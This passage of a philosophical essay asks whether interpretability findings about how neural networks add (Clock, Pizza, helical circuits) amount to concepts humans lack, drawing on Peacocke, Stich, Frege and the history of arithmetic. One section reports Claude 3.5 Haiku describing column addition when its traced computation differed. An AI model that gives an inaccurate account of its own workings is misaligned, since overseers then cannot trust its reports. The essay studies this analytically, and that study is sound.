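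Christopher Peacocke took another approach in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). He held that a concept can be identified by the condition for possessing it, which often concerns the inferences a thinker finds compelling without further argument. To have the concept "and", for example, someone must find it compelling to infer a conjunction from two separate claims, and to infer either claim from the conjunction. A similar condition for "angle" might require a thinker to find it compelling that a full turn leaves an object facing the same way as before.

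The network's behaviour fits that principle perfectly, since 126 and 13 land on the same point. But they do so because sines and cosines repeat, not because the network draws an inference from a thought about full turns. So there is no step at which the network could find the principle compelling or fail to.

Large language models such as GPT-J and Llama complicate the question because they were trained on text about angles in many contexts and can produce sentences about doors, triangles and compass bearings. Whatever this ability amounts to, it is a better candidate for a concept of an angle than the circles in the model's arithmetic. A model could have both without any connection between them. Nobody has shown that the part of the model that handles sentences about angles plays any role when the model adds 27 and 48, or that the adding circuit contributes to those sentences.

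### Principled understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think that even the small network has a form of understanding. They take understanding something to mean seeing how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three varieties. Conceptual understanding connects the many ways one thing can appear. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. Principled understanding, which they rank highest, connects many facts through a rule that generates them. Their main example of principled understanding is the modular-addition circuit.

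Their example of conceptual understanding is very different. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activity of a Claude model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether it appears in a description, another language or a picture. When they set activity along this direction to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The direction links different appearances of one object and affects what the model writes.

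Beckmann and Queloz argue that the addition circuit satisfies the main conditions that philosophers have proposed for explanatory understanding. The circuit replaces thousands of memorized sums with one compact procedure and uses it consistently. The procedure relies on true trigonometric identities. It also lets the network handle new cases correctly, an ability that many philosophers associate with grasping a principle. Weight decay acts somewhat like a preference for simple explanations, since it penalizes the network for keeping the memorized sums.

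These conditions may be too easy to satisfy. Marr's cash register can add prices that no shopper has combined before. Its mechanism is compact, it uses the same procedure every time, and the procedure depends on true facts about arithmetic. If that is enough for principled understanding, the register understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that engineers gave the register its rule, whereas the network found its own and dropped the memorized cases. But if someone copied the trained weights into a second network that had never been trained, the copy would add in exactly the same way, and on this reply it wouldn't understand addition. History already matters in this way on accounts where a state gets its function from training. But anyone who defends the reply has to accept that the compact circuit alone doesn't amount to understanding.

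Following a principle is also different from grasping it. Beckmann and Queloz write that the network discovered the principle behind the sums. The trigonometric identities explain why the Clock works, but the network doesn't represent them as facts. Its weights produce the products and sums in those identities, if it uses them at all. On Yip and colleagues' account of the same task, rows of neurons approximate an integral, which would make the principle a different one. Researchers can change their view of which principle the circuit follows while the network's abilities stay the same, which would be odd if the network grasped the principle.

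If each level of the hierarchy builds on the one below, principled understanding should require conceptual understanding. But in the small network, each number appears only as a single symbol, so there are no different appearances to connect. Llama comes closer to conceptual understanding, since it adds 6 and 8 with many of the same neurons whether the 8 is a numeral or stands for August. However, the evidence that Llama follows a single compact principle is much weaker. The best evidence for the top level therefore comes from the small network, and the best for the bottom level from large models.

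Beckmann and Queloz limit the claim in two ways. First, they call the network's understanding crystallized, after the psychological term for learned knowledge and practised skill, because the circuit can't change after training. Fluid understanding would mean finding a new principle on the spot. Second, they describe large models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms working in parallel, where a crude mechanism can override a good circuit. For example, researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of a syllogism correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the syllogism's content can override it. The models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples when its premises were absurd. Correct sums from a large model are therefore weak evidence that it used a principle to get them.

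"Principled understanding" is a reasonable name for the network's shift from memorized sums to a procedure that covers all of them. But a teacher who says that a pupil understands addition means much more than that.

### Knowledge that its owner can't use in thought

Cognitive scientists have long studied states that guide a person's behaviour but that the person can't use in reasoning. English speakers say "a big red ball" and find "a red big ball" odd, though most have never thought about a rule for ordering adjectives. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition hold that speakers tacitly know a whole grammar, which they use whenever they speak but can't state.

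In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), Stephen Stich argued that such states are not beliefs, because people have no conscious access to them and they are largely cut off from the rest of a person's inferences. He called them subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. Stich imagined someone who believes that if a certain grammatical rule is correct, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Even if the person's brain does use that rule to process language, the person won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule can't combine with the belief. If the person believed the rule in the ordinary sense, they would draw that conclusion at once.

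The second mark is easier to apply to a language model because it doesn't require a view on whether models are conscious. Suppose a prompt tells a model to write "blue" if it adds by combining angles and "red" if it carries digits. The word it writes might depend on text about language models in its training data. The circuit would count as more than subdoxastic only if the word depended on how the model actually adds.

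The isolation is only partial, because a model can use the sum from its adding circuit in other tasks, such as naming a month, comparing prices or writing a sentence about the total. A person's grammar is similar, because the meaning of a sentence enters their thinking while the rules that helped to produce it do not.

None of this counts against representation. Yetman notes that the standard examples of representation in cognitive science, such as cognitive maps and feature detectors, are unconscious.

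It need not count against knowledge either, if knowledge can be tacit. The philosopher Martin Davies (1990) required, among other things, that a process be causally systematic, meaning that where its inputs and outputs follow a pattern, a common mechanism is responsible for all the cases. A network that had memorized each sum separately would fail this test because its answers would have no common cause. The Clock network passes, since every sum goes through the same few circles. Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge, but *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that features of the transformer architecture let transformers meet his conditions. That paper is about knowledge of meaning, not arithmetic, but the small adding networks are an even clearer case of a common mechanism.

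A mammal's sense of place is an even closer parallel to the Clock because it seems to use a similar code. Grid cells, which neuroscientists described in rats in 2005, each fire at many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. A group of cells with the same spacing therefore indicates only the rat's phase, meaning its position within one repeat of the pattern. Other groups have different spacings.

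*What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* (Fiete, Burak and Brookings, 2008) showed mathematically that a few such groups together can identify a position over a range far larger than any one spacing. As a simplified example, suppose a rat is on a straight track and has two groups with spacings of 40 and 70 centimetres. At the 100-centimetre mark, the phases are 20 and 30. If the rat runs another 50 centimetres, each group adds 50 and wraps around without passing a carry to the other. This gives 30 and 10, the phases of the 150-centimetre mark. The pairs of phases repeat only every 280 centimetres.

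In 2013 Jacobs and colleagues reported cells with grid-like firing in people navigating a virtual environment. If these cells do in people what Fiete and colleagues proposed for rats, then people have always used a code with several periods to keep track of where they are, without needing the concept of a phase. A taxi driver who learns about grid cells won't recognize them from experience. The comparison has a weak point, since Fiete and colleagues' 2008 paper analyses what the code could do and doesn't show how the rest of the brain reads it. Still, the comparison shows that a periodic code inside a thinker need not give the thinker any periodic concepts.

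### What happens when someone asks the model

Unlike a rat, a language model can be asked about its methods. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 and then asked how it had got the answer. The model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. It was describing the method taught in school, but the researchers had traced two parallel paths in its computation.

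Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the model's explanation and its method to how it learned each. It learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and it learned to add because correct sums improved its predictions. Nothing in this training forced the explanation to match the method.

The reply is good evidence that the model's description of this sum did not come from the circuit that produced it. But the model applied the concept of a carry correctly to a new pair of numbers, so we shouldn't conclude that it lacks the concept. One wrong report also doesn't rule out that models have some access to their own states. Beckmann and Queloz mention evidence for features that track how confident a model is in an answer, and a model might report its confidence more accurately than its method.

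A correct report would prove just as little. A newer model trained on papers about the Clock might describe its own addition as combining angles. The description could be correct, but the model would have learned it from the papers, as a patient might learn about grid cells from a textbook. A researcher would have to change the mechanism and see whether the report changed with it. If the researcher disabled one path, leaving the model dependent on another, and the model still described the same method, its report would not be tracking the mechanism.

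People also misdescribe their own mental processes. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings, but they cited the quality of the fabric as their reason. Their mistake doesn't show that they lacked the concept of position. Similarly, we can't tell from a model's account of its own arithmetic whether it has the concepts that researchers use to describe that arithmetic.

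### When the carry is written down

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its method after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce that answer. Many models now write out their reasoning first, and the written steps become part of the input for later steps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examines whether a carry that a model writes down contributes to its sum.

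Dalton used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an openly available model, and two published versions from earlier in its training. The first had learned to imitate example answers, the second had also learned from preferences between answers, and the final model had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. All three added numbers of two, four and six digits, sometimes giving only the answer and sometimes reasoning step by step.

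Probes could easily read the carries from the model's activity, with similar accuracy in the first and final versions, but controlling the carries was much harder. Dalton chose pairs of problems that differed in whether a particular column received a carry, and where the carry should change only one digit of the answer. In 34 + 52, for example, a carry into the tens column would change the answer from 86 to 96. One method searched for the part of the activity to swap between the two problems. It produced the expected answer in 1.6% of 64 pairs for the first version and 12.5% for the final one. Directly replacing the activity just before the calculation never worked in another 64 pairs.

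By Harding's standard, the internal activity contains information about the carry, but these experiments don't establish that the model uses it. Dalton points out that the study may have missed the right intervention.

The written carries gave a more positive result. Dalton blocked the model's attention to selected steps of its reasoning and let it continue. Blocking a step that applied a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", changed the affected digit about as often as blocking a random step. The preceding step often states the carry too, so Dalton then blocked both. In the final version, this changed the digit significantly more often than blocking a random pair of steps. It also disturbed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the missing carry can't explain the whole effect.

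The final version was also the only one whose accuracy clearly improved when it reasoned in writing, by 6.2 percentage points on problems it completed both ways. When Dalton gave each version a solution written by another and asked for the final answer, all three did best with solutions from the final version, though they may only have been copying the result. The preference-trained version's predictions depended strongly on the written carries, but it did not add noticeably better, so sensitivity to the carry is not enough for accuracy.

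The study covers one small model, and its analysis of the model's reasoning leaves out attempts that never reached an answer. Within those limits, a written carry can affect the answer it describes, which Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation could not. Later steps can also repeat, check or correct the carry, so it is open to the rest of the model's reasoning in a way that Stich's subdoxastic states are not. The carry is therefore a much better candidate than the angle for a concept that a language model has and uses when it adds, and it is one that the model could have learned from any arithmetic textbook.

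## What would make such a mechanism a concept that humans lack?

People already have the concept of a carry, so finding one inside a model doesn't give them a new concept. The circles look more promising, but whether they amount to a concept that humans lack depends on what "lack" means. It could mean at least four things: that the mechanism sorts cases as no human concept does, that it follows a procedure no person had, that it can't be put into human terms, or merely that no person both uses it and can communicate about it. None of these requires the network itself to have the concept in the demanding sense that Evans and Peacocke had in mind.

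### Sorting cases in a new way

A concept applies to some things and not to others, which Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, treats as one of its essential roles. A new concept might therefore be one that separates things in a way no human concept does. Researchers can check this by asking people to predict whether a model's concept applies to new examples, which *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests as a test of how well people understand the concept. If people predict badly with every concept they have, the model is sorting by something else.

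Image classifiers seem to provide real cases. Freiesleben cites Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who concluded that these networks use patterns that people don't, and that these patterns reliably predict what a picture shows. For instance, a network might recognize a sweater by a typical texture, while a person relies on features that are easier to see from a distance.

However, this test would count too many things as concepts. The numbers 0 to 112 have 2¹¹³ subsets, or about 10³⁴, and people have thought of hardly any of them. If 4, 17, 52 and 98 were drawn at random, probably no human concept would pick out exactly those four numbers, but people wouldn't be missing anything. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make a similar count for a network's internal states. With N possible states there are 2ᴺ properties, far more than anyone could describe compactly.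 They acknowledge that most of these properties are arbitrary and that only those the model reliably tracks and uses matter. The count therefore leaves room for unfamiliar concepts but doesn't show that any exist.

The test also can't distinguish between concepts that sort things identically. Every triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, and the reverse, so "equilateral" and "equiangular" apply to the same triangles. Yet a pupil can understand both words and still need a proof of this, so they seem to express two different concepts.

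### Sense and reference

The logician Gottlob Frege gave the classic account of such cases in 1892. He distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, which contains the way it presents that thing. Suppose a, b and c are the lines from each corner of a triangle to the middle of the opposite side. "The point where a and b cross" and "the point where b and c cross" refer to the same point, but their senses differ, and it takes some geometry to discover that the point is the same.

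Moschovakis, in *Sense and denotation as algorithm and value*, turns this into a claim about computation, in which the sense of an expression is an algorithm and its reference is the value that the algorithm produces. On this view, someone who adds 55 and 71 in columns and subtracts 113 arrives at the same reference as the Clock, 13, by way of a different sense. A person could be certain that the first method gives 13 and doubt that adding up five cosines would single out the same number. So two systems can compute the same function without having the same concept. (Frege himself used "concept" for what a predicate refers to, but Peacocke and many later philosophers tell concepts apart by sense.)

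In one of his examples, by contrast, Freiesleben writes that a child has learned the concept of addition if she can correctly answer moderately difficult problems she has never faced before. By that standard the method is irrelevant, and the Clock offers no concept that the child lacks. Teachers apply this standard when they mark only the answers, and one closer to Frege's when they ask pupils to show their working.

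### When is a procedure new?

If a difference in sense makes a difference in concept, a procedure that no person had could be a concept that humans lack. A good argument for this is that a procedure makes some inferences easy. Someone who pictures addition modulo 113 as turning a dial can see at once that adding 112 is the same as going back one mark, while someone who knows only columns and remainders has to work it out.

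New procedures are easy to invent. To add 27 and 15, one could add 1,000,003 to each and then subtract 2,000,006 from the total. Perhaps nobody has ever added that way, but it would be odd to call it a new concept, because it is the old procedure with extra steps that cancel out. To justify that judgment, we need a standard for when two procedures are the same.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise standard captures what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm for finding the largest number that divides two others. The usual version divides repeatedly. With 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves 0, so the answer is 6. The version closer to Euclid's own text repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, which turns 48 and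 18 into 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6. A third version uses the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number. Since 48 is 6 short of 54, which is three times 18, this version reaches 6 in one step.

Mathematicians call all of these the Euclidean algorithm. A child who can subtract but not divide can follow only one of the first two. On a very simple machine that divides by repeated subtraction, though, those two could be the same program.

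According to Blass and colleagues, whether two versions of an algorithm count as the same depends mainly on the purpose of the comparison. A programmer short of memory may treat them as different because one stores more. A mathematician who wants to extend the method from numbers to polynomials cares about the underlying idea, although Blass and colleagues doubt that "the same idea" has a clear meaning either.

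Even one person with one purpose can have trouble deciding whether two methods are the same algorithm, because small changes add up. Suppose a teacher sorts a hundred exams by dividing them into small piles, ordering each pile by inserting one exam at a time, and merging the piles. Making the piles slightly larger hardly seems to change the method. But the method is merge sort when each pile holds one exam and insertion sort when a single pile holds all hundred, and computer scientists teach these as two different algorithms.

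Zhong and colleagues built a similar chain of networks between the Pizza and the Clock by blending two kinds of attention, but the boundary between the two algorithms is fairly sharp. Training may therefore produce natural groups even where the definition of an algorithm doesn't supply them.

Other researchers have proposed formal standards for comparing programs. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which are step-by-step records of what a program does, so two programs written differently can count as the same algorithm. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, defines a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no test of sameness. One program can be turned into another by a chain of rewriting rules, none of which may change what any program computes. Each chain is scored by the length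 of the shortest description of its most complicated rule, and the distance is the lowest score of any chain.

Doubrovinski's measure of the distance between programs won't settle whether the Clock is new. Doubrovinski proves that every function has programs that are arbitrarily far apart, which fits the intuition that some methods really are different. But under this measure a long chain of small rewrites counts as no bigger than the largest rewrite in it, so merge sort and insertion sort might come out close together. Doubrovinski also proves that no program can estimate the distance even roughly for functions with infinitely many inputs, such as ordinary addition.

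### Putting it into human terms

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a much higher bar with their alien concepts, which nobody can translate into human terms. The best argument for this bar is that a concept was never beyond human thought if a good teacher could get it across in an afternoon. Their hope that alien concepts are rare or absent is called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of any intelligence within a certain "explanatory complexity class", and in its weak form they can understand most of it. Under both, people can take as much time as they need and use concise explanations, memory aids and other tools.

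Ayonrinde and Jaburi model the principle on the result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. They hope for a similar theory in which some minds can understand any other mind in their class. But they leave the class undefined, so nobody can test the principle yet. The comparison also has a weakness, because a person can simulate a system without understanding it. A patient person with enough paper could carry out every multiplication GPT-J performs for 27 + 48 and arrive at 75 without learning anything about how the model adds.

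Freiesleben's example of the smartphone shows why untranslatability is too strict a test of whether people lack a concept. A hundred years ago nobody had the concept of a smartphone, and now children learn it. Yet it was already translatable then, since an engineer in the 1920s could have followed a description of a pocket telephone that shows films.

Failing to find words for a concept also doesn't prove that humans lack it. People recognize smells they can't describe, and Pierucci and colleagues note that the ease of naming smells varies sharply between languages. People may only need a new word. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a method for teaching language models new words without changing the models themselves. The models can then explain in ordinary language how they process data that the researchers chose. Such explanations need checking,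 since Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition was wrong. One check is whether people who read the explanation can predict the model's behaviour on new cases.

### Using it and talking about it

Freiesleben defines a human concept as one that at least one person uses and can communicate about. Under this definition, humans can gain and lose concepts. People who lived 100,000 years ago, for example, probably had rich concepts for hunting that nobody understands today.

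Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, point out that people share concepts partly because they have to talk to each other about the world, while the training of machine-learning models has not required effective communication. A network that represents numbers for its own later layers can use any representation that gives correct sums, so we shouldn't expect its categories to match ours.

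Still, the definition classifies some cases oddly. A mechanism becomes a human concept as soon as one researcher works it out and explains it to a colleague, even though almost everyone else still lacks it. The random set of four numbers counts as a concept humans lack until somebody uses it. "Uses" is also ambiguous, since the researchers who described the Clock use it to predict how networks behave, but presumably not to add numbers themselves.

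### Four mechanisms

Three of the mechanisms in the table are real. The fourth is a hypothetical feature in a network that adds modulo 113. It responds to 40 of the 113 numbers, and the network makes mistakes without it. It also appears in separately trained networks, but nobody can find anything the 40 numbers have in common.

| Mechanism | Sorts cases in a new way? | A procedure no person had? | Untranslatable? | Outside human use and communication? |
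|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, modulo 113 | No | Only in its details | No | Until about 2023 |
| Helical addition in GPT-J | None found | Unknown | Not the helix; the adding step is open | Not the helix; the adding step still is |
| Pizza | No | Yes, unless described very broadly | No | Until about 2023 |
| Unnamed feature | Yes | Not by itself | Open | Yes, for now |

The Clock's answers sort pairs of numbers exactly as ordinary modular addition does, so they involve no new concept. Its intermediate steps group numbers in a way that is unfamiliar to most people, but mathematicians who study sums of sets already work with groupings of this kind, which they call Bohr sets. On the circle with frequency 14, for example, 13 sits 6.4 degrees from 110 but 44.6 degrees from 12. No everyday concept groups 13 with 110, and they don't even leave the same remainder when divided by 8.

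The Clock is an old procedure if we describe it only as turning a dial. The detailed procedure, which scores 113 candidate answers on five circles, is probably new, since nobody is known to have added two whole numbers that way, but every step comes from school trigonometry. It is certainly translatable, since a reader can use it to work through 55 + 71 with a calculator.

The Pizza is more plausibly a new procedure. Broadly, it averages two numbers and doubles the result, which a child could do. But it has trouble with pairs that lie opposite each other on a circle, a weakness that no school method shares. For the Pizza, 35 + 91 is harder than 55 + 71, which nothing in column addition would suggest. Still, the explanation uses only midpoints, angles and absolute values, so the Pizza is no more alien than the Clock.

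Helical addition is harder to judge because researchers understand only part of it. People have concepts for everything that GPT-J's circles track, such as the last digit and a number's position within a hundred. The unexplained step that combines two helices into one might be a procedure people already know, a new one, or a collection of heuristics rather than a single procedure. People can't yet use or communicate that step because nobody can describe it, but this isn't evidence that nobody ever will.

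The unnamed feature passes the sorting test by construction. It isn't a procedure, although the network might need an unfamiliar procedure to compute it. Whether it is translatable depends on what counts as a translation. Anyone could write down the 40 numbers, learn the list and teach it to others, which might make it a human concept by Freiesleben's definition, but they still wouldn't know why the network needs those numbers.

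Small arithmetic networks are a poor place to look for concepts humans lack. Any way of grouping 113 numbers can be written out on one page, so we can always describe the grouping, even if we may not be able to explain the reason for it. A language model takes texts of every kind as input, so we can't list all the texts that one of its features responds to.

### Novelty has a date

The table gives 2023 for the Clock and the Pizza because Nanda, Zhong and their colleagues published their papers that year. A mechanism becomes a human concept when someone describes it clearly enough for others to use the description. By Freiesleben's definition, therefore, nobody can present a clear example of a concept that humans still lack, because presenting it would give humans the concept.

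The claim that people lacked a concept before a certain date is easier to defend, but it requires evidence about what people knew. Someone may have used a method without writing it down, or later generations may have forgotten it. Researchers can at least compare a chess model's concepts with a large record of human games, but no comparable record exists of how people have added.

A researcher can't explain an alien concept, so it could always be an ordinary concept that nobody has explained well yet. Pierucci and colleagues try to get around this by separating the task of finding a representation from the task of interpreting it. Researchers can locate an internal pattern, measure when it is active and change it to see what happens, without being able to say what it represents. The group suggests looking for patterns that recur reliably and affect the model's behaviour, but for which every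 attempted description is weak or unstable.

Such a pattern would be worth studying, but it might not be a concept that humans lack. The networks' method for modular multiplication was hard to describe until the Discrete-Log Clock put the numbers in a different order and showed that the method was again addition on a circle.

### Researchers find what they know

Nanda and colleagues could recognize the Clock because they knew trigonometry and Fourier analysis. If the network had used mathematics that nobody had developed, they might have seen only noise. So the mechanisms researchers have explained are a biased sample of those that networks contain.

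Pierucci and colleagues compare this with a puzzle attributed to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who wondered why nobody had seen any sign of aliens in such a large universe. Networks can represent information in an enormous number of ways, yet the concepts researchers find in them are nearly always familiar, probably because of how researchers search. A probe needs labelled examples, and other methods start with a contrast that researchers choose, such as polite and rude text. Researchers tend to judge even methods that need no labels as successful when people can name what they find. Freiesleben makes the same objection to a technique for testing whether an image classifier uses a concept. The technique requires example pictures of the concept, so it can't discover one that people don't have. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have done little to find and describe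 concepts that matter to a model but don't match human categories.

The effect appears in research on arithmetic. Most of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers failed their strict test for circular embeddings, but the circular networks became the famous ones.

A biased sample could be hiding much more in some cases than in others. Nanda and colleagues' main network did better with only its five frequencies left in the scores, so those scores leave little room for an unrecognized mechanism that helps with the sums. In Gemma, by contrast, circles accounted for less than a quarter of the effect that Juan and colleagues were trying to explain. The rest might be familiar digits in some other form, or something for which people have no concept. A researcher looking for unfamiliar concepts should start with a model like Gemma, where the familiar explanation leaves the most unexplained.

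Freiesleben speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably many more useful concepts that humans don't use than ones they do. He and König doubt that people will ever understand the "concepts" of machine-learning models, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that people will. A growing list of explained mechanisms can't show which view is right, because it includes only mechanisms that people could explain.

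### Concepts that upset other concepts

People might also detect a missing concept by its effects on concepts they already have. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But diving into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both poles at once, which makes no sense without the concept of depth on a round Earth.

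To detect this in a model, they compare two concepts that researchers have labelled with a direction that an unsupervised method found in the model's activity. Let Z be the similarity between the two labelled concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be the similarity of each to the unlabelled direction. The three are "frustrated" if

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z)\neq\operatorname{sign}(S_1S_2)$$

In the traveller's case, the two distances oppose each other, so Z is negative. Depth opposes both distances, so S₁ and S₂ are negative and their product is positive. The similarities give more weight to directions that affect the model's prediction, especially where the model is uncertain. In 50 simulations of each world, the score was significantly higher for a round Earth than for a flat one (p = 0.005), while a version using ordinary geometric similarity showed no significant difference (p = 0.118).

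Modular addition seems to be a close parallel. Someone who knows only the number line expects that moving away from 0 means moving towards 112. On a dial with 113 marks, 112 and 0 are neighbours, so a pointer that moves from 80 to 100 gets closer to both.

However, this case fails the formal test. On the number line, the distance from 112 is always 112 minus the distance from 0, so a linear model would represent the two distances by exactly opposite directions. Any third direction that resembles one is equally unlike the other, so S₁S₂ can't be positive and no direction can produce frustration. Measuring the distances around the dial would avoid this, but only someone who already had the idea of wrapping would measure them that way. The traveller can discover depth because distances on the Earth are measured and can come out unexpectedly, whereas the distance between two numbers follows from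 the numbers themselves.

Other arithmetic features could meet the definition too easily. Suppose researchers label the numbers that leave remainder 0 when divided by 3 and those that leave remainder 1, but forget those that leave remainder 2. Each group excludes the other two, so all three correlations are negative, as they are for the two poles and depth. If these groups mattered for the task, the score could correctly show that the researchers' list lacked a concept, even though schoolchildren have that concept.

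An arithmetic mechanism could therefore show concept frustration without being a concept humans lack. There is no particular reason to expect frustration in the Clock, because its waves at different frequencies are uncorrelated over all 113 numbers. The score could be more useful for the invented feature with 40 numbers. It might draw researchers' attention to the feature before they had a name for it, and they would then have to find out whether a mathematician had already named it.

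## Have new methods for old tasks given people new concepts?

New methods for adding or multiplying have sometimes given people new concepts, even though they give the same answers as the old methods. People have changed how they do arithmetic several times, and some of those changes introduced ideas that people still use, though they no longer use the methods.

### Place value and zero

In Roman numerals, a number is the total of its symbols, so CCXXVIII is 228. Adding is easy. To add CXV, or 115, one combines all the symbols and exchanges the two Vs for an X, which gives CCCXXXXIII, or 343. Multiplying is harder, because each pair of symbols needs its own rule (V times X is L, but V times L is CCL) and larger numbers need new symbols.

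In a place-value system, a symbol's value depends on its position. The Babylonians used such a system with base 60 from around 2000 BC, and the decimal version developed in India. One small table of products is then enough to multiply numbers of any size, because 4 × 2 = 8 also gives 40 × 20 and 400 × 2 once the zeros are added.

Place-value numerals need a way to show an empty column, as the 0 in 205 does. A mark for an empty column can be just a placeholder, but in 628 the Indian astronomer Brahmagupta treated zero as a number, giving rules for calculating with it and with negative numbers. Zero as a number has uses beyond writing numerals. It is the sum of 5 and −5, for example, and any equation can be written with zero on one side. Place value probably made this idea easier to reach, but it wasn't enough by itself. The Babylonians calculated with place value for many centuries and, as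 far as historians know, didn't treat zero as a number.

Another idea is that this way of writing numbers doesn't depend on base ten. The numeral 47 means 4x + 7 with x = 10. The same pattern gives Babylonian numerals with x = 60 and the binary numerals that computers use with x = 2. Leaving x unspecified gives a polynomial, which behaves like a numeral without carries.

### Multiplying by adding

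In the decades before 1614, astronomers and other people with long products to work out could use prosthaphaeresis, whose name comes from the Greek for adding and subtracting. It requires a table of cosines and the identity

$$\cos\alpha\cos\beta=\tfrac12\left[\cos(\alpha-\beta)+\cos(\alpha+\beta)\right]$$

To multiply 47 by 26, one shifts the decimal points and looks up the angles whose cosines are 0.47 and 0.26. They are 61.966 and 74.930 degrees. Their difference is 12.964 degrees and their sum is 136.896. The cosines of these two angles are 0.9745 and −0.7301, and half their total is 0.1222. Shifting the decimal point back gives 1,222. (The Clock uses similar identities for the opposite purpose, since it multiplies coordinates in order to add angles.)

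John Napier's logarithms, published in 1614, made this much simpler. In the base-ten version that Henry Briggs developed, the logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 10 to get that number. Instead of multiplying 47 by 26, one can add their logarithms, 1.6721 and 1.4150, to get 3.0871, and then use a table to find that this is the logarithm of 1,222, to four decimal places.

People multiplied with logarithm tables and slide rules until the 1970s, when electronic calculators replaced both. The logarithm survived because it already had other uses. In the 17th century, mathematicians found it in the area under the curve y = 1/x, where the area from 1 to 6 equals the area from 1 to 2 plus the area from 1 to 3. It also describes how long something that grows at a steady rate takes to reach a given size. McCracken and colleagues used it for a purpose other than multiplying when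 they proved that the number of frequencies an adding network needs grows with the logarithm of its modulus.

Replacing numbers with indices, so that adding the indices multiplies the numbers, also works without any curve. Percy Ludgate, an Irish inventor, used this method to multiply single digits in a mechanical calculator, and the Discrete-Log Clock uses it to multiply remainders.

Prosthaphaeresis contributed much less. Its identity is still useful, for instance to engineers who combine radio signals, but it follows from formulas for the cosine of a sum that astronomers had known for centuries. The method put old trigonometry to a new use, and the Clock does much the same with school trigonometry.

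### Three products instead of four

Multiplying two n-digit numbers the way schools teach takes n² single-digit multiplications. In 1960 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov presented his conjecture at a Moscow State University seminar that every method needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as n². According to Scientific American, Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, disproved it in a week. The result appeared in *Multiplication of many-digital numbers by automatic computers* (Karatsuba and Ofman, 1962), a two-page paper that Kolmogorov presented to the journal.

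To multiply 47 by 26, the school method needs four products: 4 × 2, 4 × 6, 7 × 2 and 7 × 6. Karatsuba's method needs only three. Gashkov and Sergeev (2020), in *Multiplication*, a survey of the field, give a version that uses differences:

- 4 × 2 = 8, the number of hundreds
- 7 × 6 = 42, the number of units
- (7 − 4) × (6 − 2) = 3 × 4 = 12

The number of tens is 8 + 42 − 12 = 38, and 800 + 380 + 42 = 1,222. This works because 12 is (7 − 4) × (6 − 2), which multiplies out to 42 + 8 minus the two products that the method skips, 7 × 2 and 4 × 6. Subtracting 12 from 50 therefore leaves the sum of those two products.

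Saving one product hardly matters for two-digit numbers, but the 4 and the 7 could each be a block of 500 digits. The method can then split each of the three smaller products in the same way, down to single digits. Doubling the length of the numbers triples the work instead of quadrupling it, so the work for n-digit numbers grows roughly as n to the power 1.585. For two 1,024-digit numbers, the school method takes 1,048,576 single-digit products and Karatsuba's takes 59,049, although Karatsuba's needs extra additions and subtractions.

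Computer scientists call this approach divide and conquer, and it was in use before Karatsuba's method. Merge sort already worked this way, and Gashkov and Sergeev point out that Claude Shannon had split logical functions into smaller ones. But they credit Karatsuba's result with starting the theory of fast computation, partly because many people had believed the school method was the fastest possible and partly because researchers could apply the technique to many other operations.

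The method also contains a less obvious idea, which is easier to see when the numerals are written as polynomials. The product of 4x + 7 and 2x + 6 has the form px² + qx + r, and three values determine its three coefficients. At x = 0 the product is 7 × 6 = 42. At x = −1 it is 3 × 4 = 12. The third value is the product of the leading coefficients, 4 × 2 = 8, which mathematicians treat as the value at infinity. These are Karatsuba's three products. Recovering a polynomial from its values is called interpolation, and according to Gashkov and Sergeev, every fast multiplication method since Andrei Toom's in 1963 is based on it. Toom split the numbers into more blocks and used more points. Later methods use the fast Fourier transform, which spaces the points evenly around a circle.

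### Forty-eight products for a four-by-four matrix

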